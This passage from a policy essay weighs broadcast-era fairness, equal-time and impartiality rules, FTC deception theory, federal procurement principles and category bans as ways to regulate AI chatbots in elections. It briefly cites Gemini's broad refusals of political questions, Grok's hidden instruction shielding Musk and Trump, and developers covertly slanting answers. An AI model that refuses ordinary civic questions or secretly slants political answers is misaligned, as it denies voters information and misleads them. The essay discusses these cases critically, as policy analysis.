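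Politicians also used the fairness doctrine against hostile broadcasters. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, reported in the 1970s that Democrats had organised fairness complaints in the early 1960s to pressure right-wing radio stations. Anyone designing a similar duty for AI should assume that both parties would try to use it this way.

### The equal-time revival of 2026

On January 21, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau warned television stations not to assume that talk-show interviews were exempt from the equal-time rule. Many had relied on a 2006 decision in which the bureau ruled that news interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* were exempt. Phil Angelides, the Democratic candidate for governor of California, had asked for time after his opponent, Arnold Schwarzenegger, appeared on the show. The bureau now said that the decision applied only to the facts of that case. It also said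 that it had seen no evidence that any current daytime or late-night talk show would qualify for the exemption, and that a programme with partisan motives would not. Wiley's lawyers pointed out that the bureau did not explain how it would recognise such motives.

The warning soon affected what viewers saw. Stephen Colbert, who hosted a late-night show on CBS, said in February that the network had told him not to air an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the U.S. Senate in Texas. CBS denied giving that order. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where it drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*.

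Talarico had also appeared on *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, on February 2. Nine days later the bureau wrote to KTRK, ABC's station in Houston, suggesting that it had failed to record the appearance in its public file. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, then confirmed to reporters that the agency had "an enforcement action underway" (Fortune, 2026). Talarico was still competing in a primary, so the rivals with a claim to equal time were other Democrats. The rule protects competitors for the same office or nomination, which only sometimes produces balance between the parties.

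In March the bureau ordered KTRK to petition for a ruling on whether *The View* was exempt. ABC filed the petition in May, relying on a 2002 letter in which FCC staff had found the show to be a genuine news interview programme. ABC also suggested that the equal-time law itself might not survive a First Amendment challenge today. FCC (2026), the public notice inviting comments on the petition, gives the agency's view that stations use a valuable public resource, the airwaves, and should not use it to put their "thumbs on the scale" for a candidate. Under the rule, a station may interview any candidate but must offer opponents something comparable.

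ABC objected in its *Reply Comments* to giving up airtime to guests it had not chosen. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press also urged the FCC to treat the show's interviews as exempt. Szóka and colleagues went further in a separate filing, arguing that the law is probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media but not in others. Colbert's interview illustrates their point, since airing it on CBS carried a legal risk that posting it on YouTube did not.

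On July 2 the bureau asked for two years of internal messages in which *The View*'s staff and hosts had discussed any candidate. According to ABC, it also demanded an itemised list of individual employees' political donations. These were startling requests for a government agency to make of a talk show, but the exemption partly encourages such requests. If a programme's legal status depends on why its producers chose a guest, an investigator will want to know what they were thinking. A balance duty for AI that depended on a company's motives would likewise give regulators a reason to seek its engineers' messages.

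Meanwhile *The View* had become cautious about booking candidates. Max Tani of Semafor reviewed its guests for *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (2026) and found no candidate in a competitive midterm race since February. The show told the office of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, that it could not accommodate two congressional candidates he supported, citing the inquiry as one reason. ABC's complaint exaggerated slightly in claiming that no candidate for public office had appeared. Tani noted that Senator Cory Booker, who was up for re-election, was a guest in March.

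This is more direct evidence of chilling than the radio data, because the people who made the decisions explained them at the time. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the equal-time rule. ABC blamed the combined pressure of the inquiry and a review of its broadcasting licences, and a network source told Tani that the show rarely books several local politicians anyway. A rule enforced evenly and without threatening stations' licences might deter much less.

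It was also unclear whether the rule was being enforced evenly. Wiley's lawyers thought the January guidance would logically apply to radio too, where conservative hosts dominate political talk. According to the complaint, Carr had seen no need to enforce the rule there. Shepardson (2026), in *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’*, reports that ABC made this a central objection. The equal-time rule is worded to be viewpoint-neutral, but applying it to a talk show that criticises the president and not to conservative radio makes the regulator itself appear biased.

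### What the ruling for ABC decided

On November 25, 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled for ABC in a different dispute. On April 27, President Trump had demanded that ABC fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight stations owned by ABC to apply early to renew licences due to expire between 2028 and 2031. ABC sued in August, claiming only that the government was retaliating against it for protected speech.

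In its motion, the government offered a different explanation. It said that the FCC was investigating whether ABC's parent company, Disney, had discriminated in employment, that Disney had answered the agency's questions inadequately, and that a longstanding rule allowed the agency to call for early applications in support of an investigation. The stations could continue broadcasting in the meantime, and Carr had said the agency was open-minded about the outcome.

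Judge Loren AliKhan did not accept this. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues, after finding that ABC was likely to prove retaliation. She relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Carr and counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). The order stops the early licence review. ABC had also asked her to forbid any other formal or informal pressure on its editorial decisions, but she refused because the network had not specified what those future threats might be, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn's *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. The FCC called the decision wrong and said it expected to prevail.

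AliKhan's order therefore leaves open whether *The View* is exempt from the equal-time law and whether that law is constitutional. In a passage quoted in Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), she accepted that the FCC may enforce the law but not use it to punish speech. As of early December, after the midterms, the agency had apparently not ruled on ABC's petition. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom doubted that it ever would, saying in Straight Arrow's *Viewers overwhelmingly support ‘The View’s’ fight against the FCC. Will that matter?* that "in some ways the investigation is the punishment". A duty meant to help candidates during a campaign is of little use to them if disputes about it continue after the election.

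### Britain's due impartiality

British broadcasters have a broader but less exact duty. The Communications Act 2003 requires "due impartiality" in news and in programmes on political controversies, and the regulator, Ofcom, sets out the details in its Broadcasting Code. "Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. The code expressly does not require equal time for every view or a hearing for every argument, so a programme on vaccines need not give half its time to people who think vaccines don't work.

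During elections, broadcasters must give parties and candidates due weight, which they judge partly from past results and current support. A large party therefore gets more attention than a tiny one, but a report on a particular constituency must list every candidate standing there, even if a minor candidate gets only a mention.

This avoids the absurdities of counting minutes, but someone has to decide what is appropriate. In 2024 Ofcom fined GB News, a channel popular on the right, £100,000 for an hour-long programme in which an audience questioned the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, because it had not included a wide enough range of views. GB News called this an attack on free speech. In 2025 the High Court quashed Ofcom's findings against two other GB News programmes because Ofcom had applied news rules to programmes that were not news. Weighting by past support also favours established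 parties, and a newcomer in an American primary may have no past support to count.

### Applying the duties to the two candidates

The incumbent and the challenger who each want a speech, 5,000 tailored emails and a public chatbot would gain most from an equal-time rule that covered tools. If Google supplied the incumbent's campaign with a chatbot, it would have to offer the challenger the same model at the same price, with the same limits on use. A sale would trigger the duty and leave a record, and the obvious comparison would be the terms offered to the other candidate. Enforcing the rule would not require anyone to judge the model's opinions or read the company's internal messages.

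The public file requirement could also apply to AI companies. If they had to list the campaigns they serve and any exceptions they grant, the challenger could find out that OpenAI had allowed the incumbent something its rules forbid. OpenAI could still refuse to provide the emails to either candidate, since an equal-time rule applies only once a company has served one of them.

Broadcasting's ban on censoring candidates would fit language models less well, because a station transmits a candidate's speech while a model composes it. Few people would want a law that made Claude write a candidate's lies about polling places. A more sensible law would let the company keep its rules against deception and require it to apply them to both campaigns. Equal access would also not guarantee work of equal quality.

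Reasonable access would go much further. It would override OpenAI's ban and entitle both congressional candidates to the emails and the chatbot. That could help a challenger without staff, but it would also force OpenAI to produce the mass personalised persuasion it has decided against. The need for a right of access is weaker than it was in broadcasting, at least as long as some capable company still accepts campaigns. A candidate whom OpenAI refuses can go to Google or xAI, whereas one whom every local station refused had no other way onto the air.

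The fairness doctrine's two duties would apply to what a model tells voters. The duty to cover public issues would probably have forbidden Gemini's broad refusals of 2024, which is a point in its favour. The duty to air contrasting views looks easy to meet, since a chatbot can summarise two positions on a tax plan in seconds.

The main difficulty would be supervision. The FCC judged a station's programming as a whole, and anyone with a receiver could hear it. A chatbot's output is spread across private conversations, and no user sees more than a tiny part of it. A regulator would have to read voters' political conversations, which would be alarming, or rely on its own test questions. It would also need to allow for what the user wanted, because a student who asks for the best arguments against a minimum wage to prepare for a debate is not getting a biased answer when the chatbot supplies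 them.

Equal time inside individual answers is the least workable of these ideas. The American rule has never applied to what other people say about a candidate, so a chatbot's account of the incumbent's voting record would not trigger it. If a new law covered such accounts, a voter who asked how the incumbent had voted on a farm bill might get a 200-word answer and another 200 words on a challenger who has never voted in Congress. In a race as crowded as Arizona's for governor, a simple question could produce several pages. A chatbot that speaks as the candidate, as Dean.Bot did for Dean Phillips, comes closest to an appearance in the legal sense.

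The British approach suits chatbot answers better. A chatbot asked who is running could name every declared candidate and discuss them at the length the question and the evidence justify. That would have prevented the omissions States United found in ChatGPT's answers about races for governor. The duty to name everyone is easy to check against an official list, but deciding how much to say about each candidate requires the kind of judgement that Ofcom and GB News went to court over.

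### Whether concentration can stand in for scarcity

AI companies don't use the public airwaves and need no licence to operate, so Red Lion doesn't cover them as it stands. Supporters of balance duties can argue that cost now limits the number of voices as the shortage of frequencies once did, and that the difference in cause may matter little to voters. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and a voter today has no more chance of founding a rival to OpenAI than a voter in 1969 had of founding a television network.

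American courts have treated a shortage of channels differently from a market failure. The Supreme Court rejected a market-failure argument for regulating newspapers in *Tornillo*, and it returned to the question in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. The justices declined to extend *Red Lion* to cable because cable had no comparable shortage of channels, and they held that a malfunctioning market does not by itself justify the looser standard used for broadcasting.

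But the Court upheld the law in 1997, by five votes to four. It used a less demanding test than it applies to rules about content, because a cable company controlled the only wire into most subscribers' homes and could cut off a station at will, and because the carriage rule applied whatever the stations said. Concentrated private power can thus help to justify a rule about access that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, but it has not been enough to justify a rule requiring balance in what a private company says.

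On this reasoning, a law requiring equal access to campaign tools has a much better chance than one requiring balanced answers. Its defenders would still have to show that AI companies have something like the cable company's control, which would be hard at present because voters and campaigns can switch companies. The argument would be stronger against a company whose AI reaches people by default, as Google's search summaries do, or if all the leading companies refused the same candidate.

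An equal-access law would also share a weakness of the equal-time rule: companies could comply by serving no campaigns at all, much as *The View* became wary of inviting candidates. To prevent this, Congress would have to add a duty to serve candidates, like the reasonable-access rule for broadcasters. AI services lack the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and that difference matters most for this duty.

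## The case for government action against hidden political slant

A law requiring chatbots to give balanced answers would probably fail in American courts, because the government would have to decide what counts as balanced. A rule against deception looks easier to defend. Companies could build chatbots with any politics they liked, and the rule would apply only if they sold a chatbot as objective while secretly steering it. People who doubt that rule may still accept that the government can refuse to buy a slanted product. The Trump administration has tried both approaches since July 2025.

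Grok, which xAI has marketed as truth-seeking, is the best example for this position. An investigator could compare that claim with the hidden instruction of February 2025 that shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from charges of spreading misinformation, without deciding whether the charges were true. Users happened to find that instruction, but a government agency can demand the company's records, including records of how it trained the model. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues more generally that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue once people get so much of their information through them.

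### Refusing to buy a slanted model

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explains how agencies should apply them. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending.

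*Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that it doesn't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas", and that its developers don't intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A federal employee can therefore ask for the best case for one party's tax plan. The order also lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

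Every vendor has to give the agency its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency may also request the system prompt, a description of the content filters and the results of political bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including a state's.

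Vought told agencies in the memorandum to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The memorandum isn't binding for national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply its principles there too. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

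The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on May 8, turned the principles into a contract clause. A contractor promises that its AI will not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, using paired prompts (matching requests from opposite political sides) where feasible, and check each year that the system still complies. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at its own expense, and can lose payment or the contract if it doesn't. The clause doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

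This clause goes further than Vought's memorandum. The neutrality principle prohibits developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements, while the Energy clause covers any systematic slant, including unintended slant. That protects the public better, since accidental slant can mislead people too. But the clause sets no threshold for "systematic", and the government defines or approves the tests. The contractor reports the results to the department on request and doesn't have to publish them, so voters and rival parties can't check whether officials judged one company more harshly than another.

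Procurement is legally the safer of the two approaches. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups that oppose the administration's plans for the private market, accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. A government that hires a speechwriter can choose one who writes what it wants, but it has less freedom to punish a contractor for what the contractor says elsewhere. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from losing government work in retaliation for such speech. The contractor in that case was a rubbish hauler who had criticised county officials.

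The condition could still affect ordinary voters. A company can cheaply give federal customers a different system prompt, but training a second model costs far more, so a change made in training to satisfy an agency may reach everyone who uses the model. The order's list of objectionable ideas is also one-sided. It names critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, all of which American conservatives commonly criticise. The neutrality principle applies to every ideology, but the list gives vendors good reason to worry more about offending conservatives.

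### The trade commission's theory of deception

Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, addressed the same concern in the private market. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". The FTC missed the 90-day deadline and published a proposal on July 1, 2026. In the FTC's announcement, Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

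Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a company deceives consumers if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this test to the design of AI models.

The argument starts with the FTC's contention, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), that companies have "explicitly and implicitly" promised output that "faithfully and accurately achieves users' stated objectives". A reasonable customer therefore expects an answer as good as the technology allows.

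Under this theory, a company breaks that promise when it steers the model towards an *undisclosed objective*. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary errors, often called hallucinations, don't count, because nobody designed them. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that a model has to balance accuracy with goals such as brevity and clarity, and that a user may want fiction.

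The steering must also have a *material effect*, meaning that it matters to consumers' decisions. The FTC reasons that people may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised and rely on answers that are worse by design. It cites a finding that users accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, traced to a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. The figure is reasonable evidence that a hidden slant could influence people. It is weaker evidence of whether they chose the product because they believed it was politically neutral, and it doesn't separate political questions from other kinds.

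*Disclosure can cure the deception*. A company may give its chatbot an ideology if it tells users clearly enough to change what they expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and the further the product departed from what users normally expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be. Gab AI, for example, would face little risk of government action if its customers already understood its politics.

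The last step in the FTC's argument is that federal law would override a state law that required a company to deceive its customers. The agency's main example is Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, which it says could push companies to alter accurate outputs.

Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that this theory is narrower than its rhetoric suggests. It concerns claims *about* a chatbot, so a left-wing answer would not be deceptive in itself. Kevin Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, concludes that a company could make its model as "woke" as it liked if it didn't promise otherwise. But the FTC finds such a promise in almost any advertisement for AI.

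The FTC doesn't appear to have finalized the statement as of early December. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as proposed, with no effective date. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, so the FTC would have to bring a case against a company and persuade a court that its reading of Section 5 was right.

### Checking a promise without judging the answers

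Free-market critics object that the government can't decide whether a model is objective without deciding what objectivity is. Szóka and colleagues compare chatbots to encyclopaedias. The 1922 Encyclopedia Americana promised to be free of political "prejudice or bias of any kind", yet the FTC acted against encyclopaedia publishers only over how they sold their books, never over whether the articles were fair. When it challenged advertising claims about a publication's contents, the claims concerned health and were easier to test. In 1967, for example, it acted against advertisements promising that a health encyclopaedia would answer "any health problem".

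The digital rights groups add that a model is barely usable as a chatbot after its first round of training. To make it usable, people have to decide which answers are better, so there is no untouched, neutral version that the FTC could order a company to restore. A single statement about a tax plan can be wrong, but the groups argue that calling a whole model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

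The best reply is to drop "accuracy" and enforce only specific promises. Suppose a company advertises that it gives its model no instructions favouring a candidate, but its files contain an instruction to describe the incumbent's record more warmly than the challenger's. The advertisement is false, and proving that requires no theory of political balance. Szóka and colleagues themselves accept that a chatbot's product advice can be deceptive when it conceals a financial interest. The digital rights groups support FTC action against companies that misrepresent what their AI can do, such as one that claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

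This reply defends much less of the FTC's actual proposal, which relies heavily on implied promises. Moriarty cites a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implied it was reasonably safe, but the commission refused to call the company's silence deceptive because that would expand deception "virtually without limits". It treated the silence as an *unfair* practice instead, but unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers, which would be hard to show for a slightly slanted answer about a tax plan. Companies also make different promises, so a customer could reasonably expect different things from them. The FTC quotes xAI offering "unfiltered answers" from Grok and Anthropic describing Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

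Purnell and Thierer (2026), in another free-market filing, *Comments of the R Street Institute*, object that enforcement would mean comparing each company's stated ideology with its code and outputs. They think users can already learn about bias from published tests, as they learn about a video game's politics from reviews. Such tests can show that a model leans one way but not whether its company intended the lean, and only intent matters for deception. An agency with the power to demand documents could establish intent, but the same power would let officials search engineers' messages for political motives, much as the broadcasting regulator did with *The View*. A narrower law could limit investigators to the instructions and training rules a company had adopted.

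### One-sided examples and unequal enforcement

Civil liberties groups think the proposal discriminates between viewpoints. Digital rights groups argue that the FTC marks one side of a political dispute as suspect by warning about "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'". The ACLU (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court said that the government may not correct the balance of private speech. Consumer advocates, who usually want a more active FTC, also object. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the whole statement withdrawn, arguing that it exceeds the agency's powers and ties the agency to a political agenda.

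Defenders can answer that most of this criticism concerns the FTC's examples, which it could replace. A rule against secretly favouring either party would protect Democrats from a slanted Grok as well as Republicans from a slanted Claude. That would be a fair answer if the government had shown it would enforce the rule against its allies. According to the digital rights groups, the FTC has never investigated xAI over the changes to Grok, and the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million shortly after Grok praised Hitler. The contract is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar ones that summer. The lack of any known investigation is harder to explain, because Grok's hidden instructions closely fit the FTC's own theory.

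A change of government would not remove the problem. The same groups warn that a future commission could find a "suppression of accuracy" in what a model says about climate science or vaccines, and Purnell and Thierer expect later administrations to use the power for their own ends. No party may hold more than three of the FTC's five seats, but the commission approved this proposal 2–0, with no commissioner from the minority party. A Democratic commissioner could at least have asked publicly why the examples did not include Grok.

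### Discrimination law and the conflict with Colorado

Much of the proposal concerns state laws that have little to do with what chatbots tell voters. For example, Colorado's revised law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers AI used to make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It does not cover a chatbot's answer to a voter's question about a tax plan.

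The ACLU argues that a state may prohibit an AI tool from rejecting job applicants because of their race, since this is unlawful conduct, and that consumers expect AI products to obey the law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the FTC's assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. In one example from the ACLU's filing, removing bias seems likely to make the system more accurate, because a LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women for looking for jobs more aggressively, regardless of their qualifications.

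The FTC can reply that it objects only to *undisclosed* changes, so a company is free to correct for discrimination if it tells its customers. This defends the deception theory well but badly weakens the claim against Colorado, because the two laws don't conflict if a company can satisfy both by complying with the state law and disclosing that it has done so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, and Purnell and Thierer share the FTC's worries about state regulation but urge the agency not to stretch Section 5 to address them.

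### Disclosing facts instead of confessing an ideology

The FTC's remedy for deception, a notice that a chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy, raises a constitutional problem. Courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. This notice is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and the company may sincerely believe it is false. The ACLU adds that the FTC would have wide discretion to decide whether a notice was prominent enough, so a cautious company might change its model to avoid a dispute.

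The digital rights groups propose disclosures that would require less interpretation. A company could publish its system prompt, or a standard summary of a model's technical facts, like a nutrition label. The prompt already exists, so publishing it wouldn't force the company to describe its own values. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts. The groups would delay requiring test scores because they don't think current tests reliably measure what they are supposed to.

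A published prompt can't reveal a slant that came from training, so a useful disclosure law would also need to cover any written instructions for the people or programs grading the model's answers to treat parties or candidates differently. Courts might protect those instructions from disclosure more strongly than the facts on a nutrition label, because the instructions are closer to editorial secrets.

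### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Officials can also pressure a private company informally, without passing a law or bringing a case, to change what speech it allows. This is called *jawboning*. Two Supreme Court decisions from 2024, which involved officials from both parties, set out much of the current law on it.

In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, sued Maria Vullo, who had regulated insurance in New York under a Democratic governor. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo urged insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA. According to the complaint, she also told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the suit to proceed, even though some of the insurance violations were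 real. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use the power of their office to coerce a third party into punishing its speech.

To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court considered four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the official's tone and wording, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

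*Murthy v. Missouri* concerned the Biden administration's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Missouri, Louisiana and five users sued. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to sue because they hadn't shown that specific government requests had caused specific restrictions on their posts. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had begun before much of the pressure. The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

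### Letters from Missouri and from the Senate

A year after Missouri lost that case, its Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might have violated Missouri's consumer protection law and demanded internal documents about how they shaped their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

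Under the factors in *Vullo*, these letters look much more like coercion than persuasion. Bailey could enforce the law he cited, he raised the possibility of legal consequences, and his complaint concerned an unflattering opinion about the leader of his own party. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism has no official answer, unlike the ballot deadlines that five secretaries of state asked xAI to correct in 2024. Bailey's best defence is that an attorney general must be able to ask questions before deciding whether to sue, and a letter about a documented false advertisement would be ordinary consumer protection. But a company would find it safer to have its chatbot refuse to compare presidents than to defend each comparison to a prosecutor.

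Senator Warner, a Democrat, used persuasion rather than coercion in his March 2026 letter on deceptive election material. A single senator can't fine a company or open a prosecution, and Warner's letter addressed deception regardless of which candidate it helped. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court treated a sharper letter as persuasion. Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged Amazon to stop promoting a book that she said spread Covid-19 misinformation, and the court stressed that she had no power to penalise the company.

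Warner's letter would look different if it had asked companies to suppress a lawful argument or had threatened a penalty he could help impose. Still, senators can propose laws and seek hearings, so a company might follow even a polite recommendation partly out of caution. The law permits that, but it could still make the company appear to be taking sides.

The FTC's proposal is harder to classify. Agencies routinely publish their views of the law, and companies benefit from knowing them in advance. But the digital rights groups call this one a recipe for jawboning, because its standard is vague and an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court. The FTC concedes that the line marking bias "may be difficult to draw". The groups rely on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 decision against a Rhode Island commission that sent booksellers notices about objectionable books.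 The commission couldn't ban anything, but its notices mentioned possible prosecution, and at least one distributor withdrew the listed titles.

A bookseller could see which titles had been removed, but a user whose chatbot has become more flattering about a president, or has stopped answering questions about him, may never learn that an official complained. After *Murthy*, a user who does find out still has to show that the complaint caused the change, and most of the evidence will be in the files of a company that chose to comply.

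## The case for banning whole categories of political use

A *category ban* forbids an entire kind of political use or advertising for everyone. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answer about a president can press the company to change it, but has less to complain about when a ban applies to everyone. OpenAI has two such bans, one on scaled campaign messaging and one on political ads in ChatGPT.

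Supporters like these bans partly because they are worded the same way for every side, and partly because the company doesn't have to judge anyone's claims. OpenAI only has to recognise a mass campaign email to enforce its rule against them. If it banned only false campaign emails, it would have to decide, for example, whether an incumbent's tax plan helps the middle class.

A ban can also allow time to study AI's effects and adapt to them. In an early statement quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, OpenAI said it was still studying personalised persuasion and would allow no campaign applications "until we know more". In its help centre, OpenAI now gives a broader reason, that the public, civil society and governments need "more time to adapt to AI". This is a good argument for caution, since countries can rarely rerun an election after discovering that a new product distorted it. But OpenAI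 does not say there when it will end the ban or what finding would lead it to do so.

### How social media companies handled political ads

Social media companies faced much the same choice before the 2020 presidential election. In October 2019 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would stop selling political ads worldwide, arguing that politicians should earn an audience rather than buy one. He conceded that some would say the ban favoured incumbents, but replied that many social movements had grown large without advertising. The decision cost Twitter little, because it had sold less than $3 million of political ads for the 2018 midterms.

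Twitter first planned to ban ads about political issues too. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that an oil company could still advertise itself while environmental groups could not buy ads to respond. Twitter's final rules let groups advertise about causes, with limited targeting, as long as the ads didn't refer to candidates, elections or legislation.

Google restricted targeting instead. By January 2020, and earlier in some countries, advertisers could target election ads by age, gender, postcode and the subject of a web page, but not by voter records or presumed political leaning. Every candidate could still advertise, but it was harder to tell different voters different things.

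Facebook kept selling political ads and exempted politicians from its fact-checking programme. It refused, for example, to remove a Trump campaign ad about Joe Biden and Ukraine that CNN had rejected as false. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head, said he had considered a ban but thought it would favour incumbents and whoever the press already covered. Facebook's exemption and Twitter's ban on political ads both let the companies avoid judging whether a candidate was lying, which neither wanted to do.

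In 2020 Facebook tried a temporary ban. It accepted no new political ads in the last week of the campaign and suspended all of them in the United States after the polls closed, to limit false claims about the result. The suspension, which lasted until March 2021, also affected two Georgia runoffs that would decide control of the Senate. Democrats complained that they couldn't reach voters there, and Facebook made an exception for Georgia in mid-December, about three weeks before the vote.

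Twitter's ban lasted almost four years. It ended in 2023 because Elon Musk had bought the company. By then many advertisers had left, and the industry still had no common rule for political ads.

### Europe's disappearing political ads

The European Union set out to regulate political advertising rather than ban it. Regulation 2024/900, most of which took effect on October 10, 2025, requires publishers to label political ads and disclose who paid for them, how much, and which election they concern. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people explicitly agreed to share for political advertising, and may not profile them by ethnicity, political opinion or other sensitive traits. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the Union generally may not buy political ads. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover.

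Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply with its regulation on political advertising. Google said the regulation's definition was too broad for it to identify the ads reliably at scale, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The definition does extend well beyond candidates to paid messages designed to influence legislation, so a charity that buys an ad supporting a clean air law is a political advertiser.

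A law meant to make political advertising transparent led two of the largest sellers of online ads to ban political ads. New parties have lost one of the cheapest ways to introduce themselves, while established parties can still rely on their members, press coverage and existing followers.

Something similar could happen if an American law gave AI companies expensive duties towards campaigns, because campaigns bring in so little money that few companies would hire a compliance team to keep them as customers. OpenAI's largest political customer this election cycle, the Republican National Committee, had paid it roughly $9,700, according to a Washington Post analysis excerpted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026).

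### Who depends on the ads, and what happened without them

Zuckerberg's claim about incumbents has some support. In *Political Advertising Online and Offline*, Fowler, Franz and colleagues (2020) compared Facebook's archive of political ads with television advertising records for federal, statewide and state legislative candidates in 2018. A much broader set of candidates advertised on Facebook than on television, particularly in races for lower offices. Tech for Campaigns, which runs digital ads for Democratic state candidates, put the ratio among state legislative candidates at more than ten to one in its *2020 political digital advertising report*.

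The main reason is cost. A television ad reaches a whole city and its suburbs, so a candidate may pay to reach mostly people who live outside the district. Travis Ridout, one of Fowler's co-authors, thought social media could help challengers, little-known candidates and others without many resources, according to Washington State University's *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV*. A ban on online ads therefore removes something that weaker candidates use and often can't replace. But the comparison doesn't show that the ads won them any votes.

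In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested how removing political ads affects voters. They worked with Meta during the 2020 presidential campaign, though the academics had the final say over the analysis. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and, for the last six weeks before the election, replaced all political ads in the feeds of a random subset with non-political ads. Facebook users whose feeds stayed the same saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

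The researchers detected no effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of Trump among either Democrats or Republicans. One likely reason is that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. On Facebook, 46% of the presidential ads asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade.

This result supports bans on one point, because removing both sides' ads together did not measurably reduce voters' knowledge or turnout. It also weakens the case for a ban, since the ads had not done the damage that Dorsey feared. A small effect could still matter to a campaign, however. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that an extra $1,000 of Facebook advertising produced as many as 30 net votes. An earlier study estimated that the same spending on television ads produced about six.

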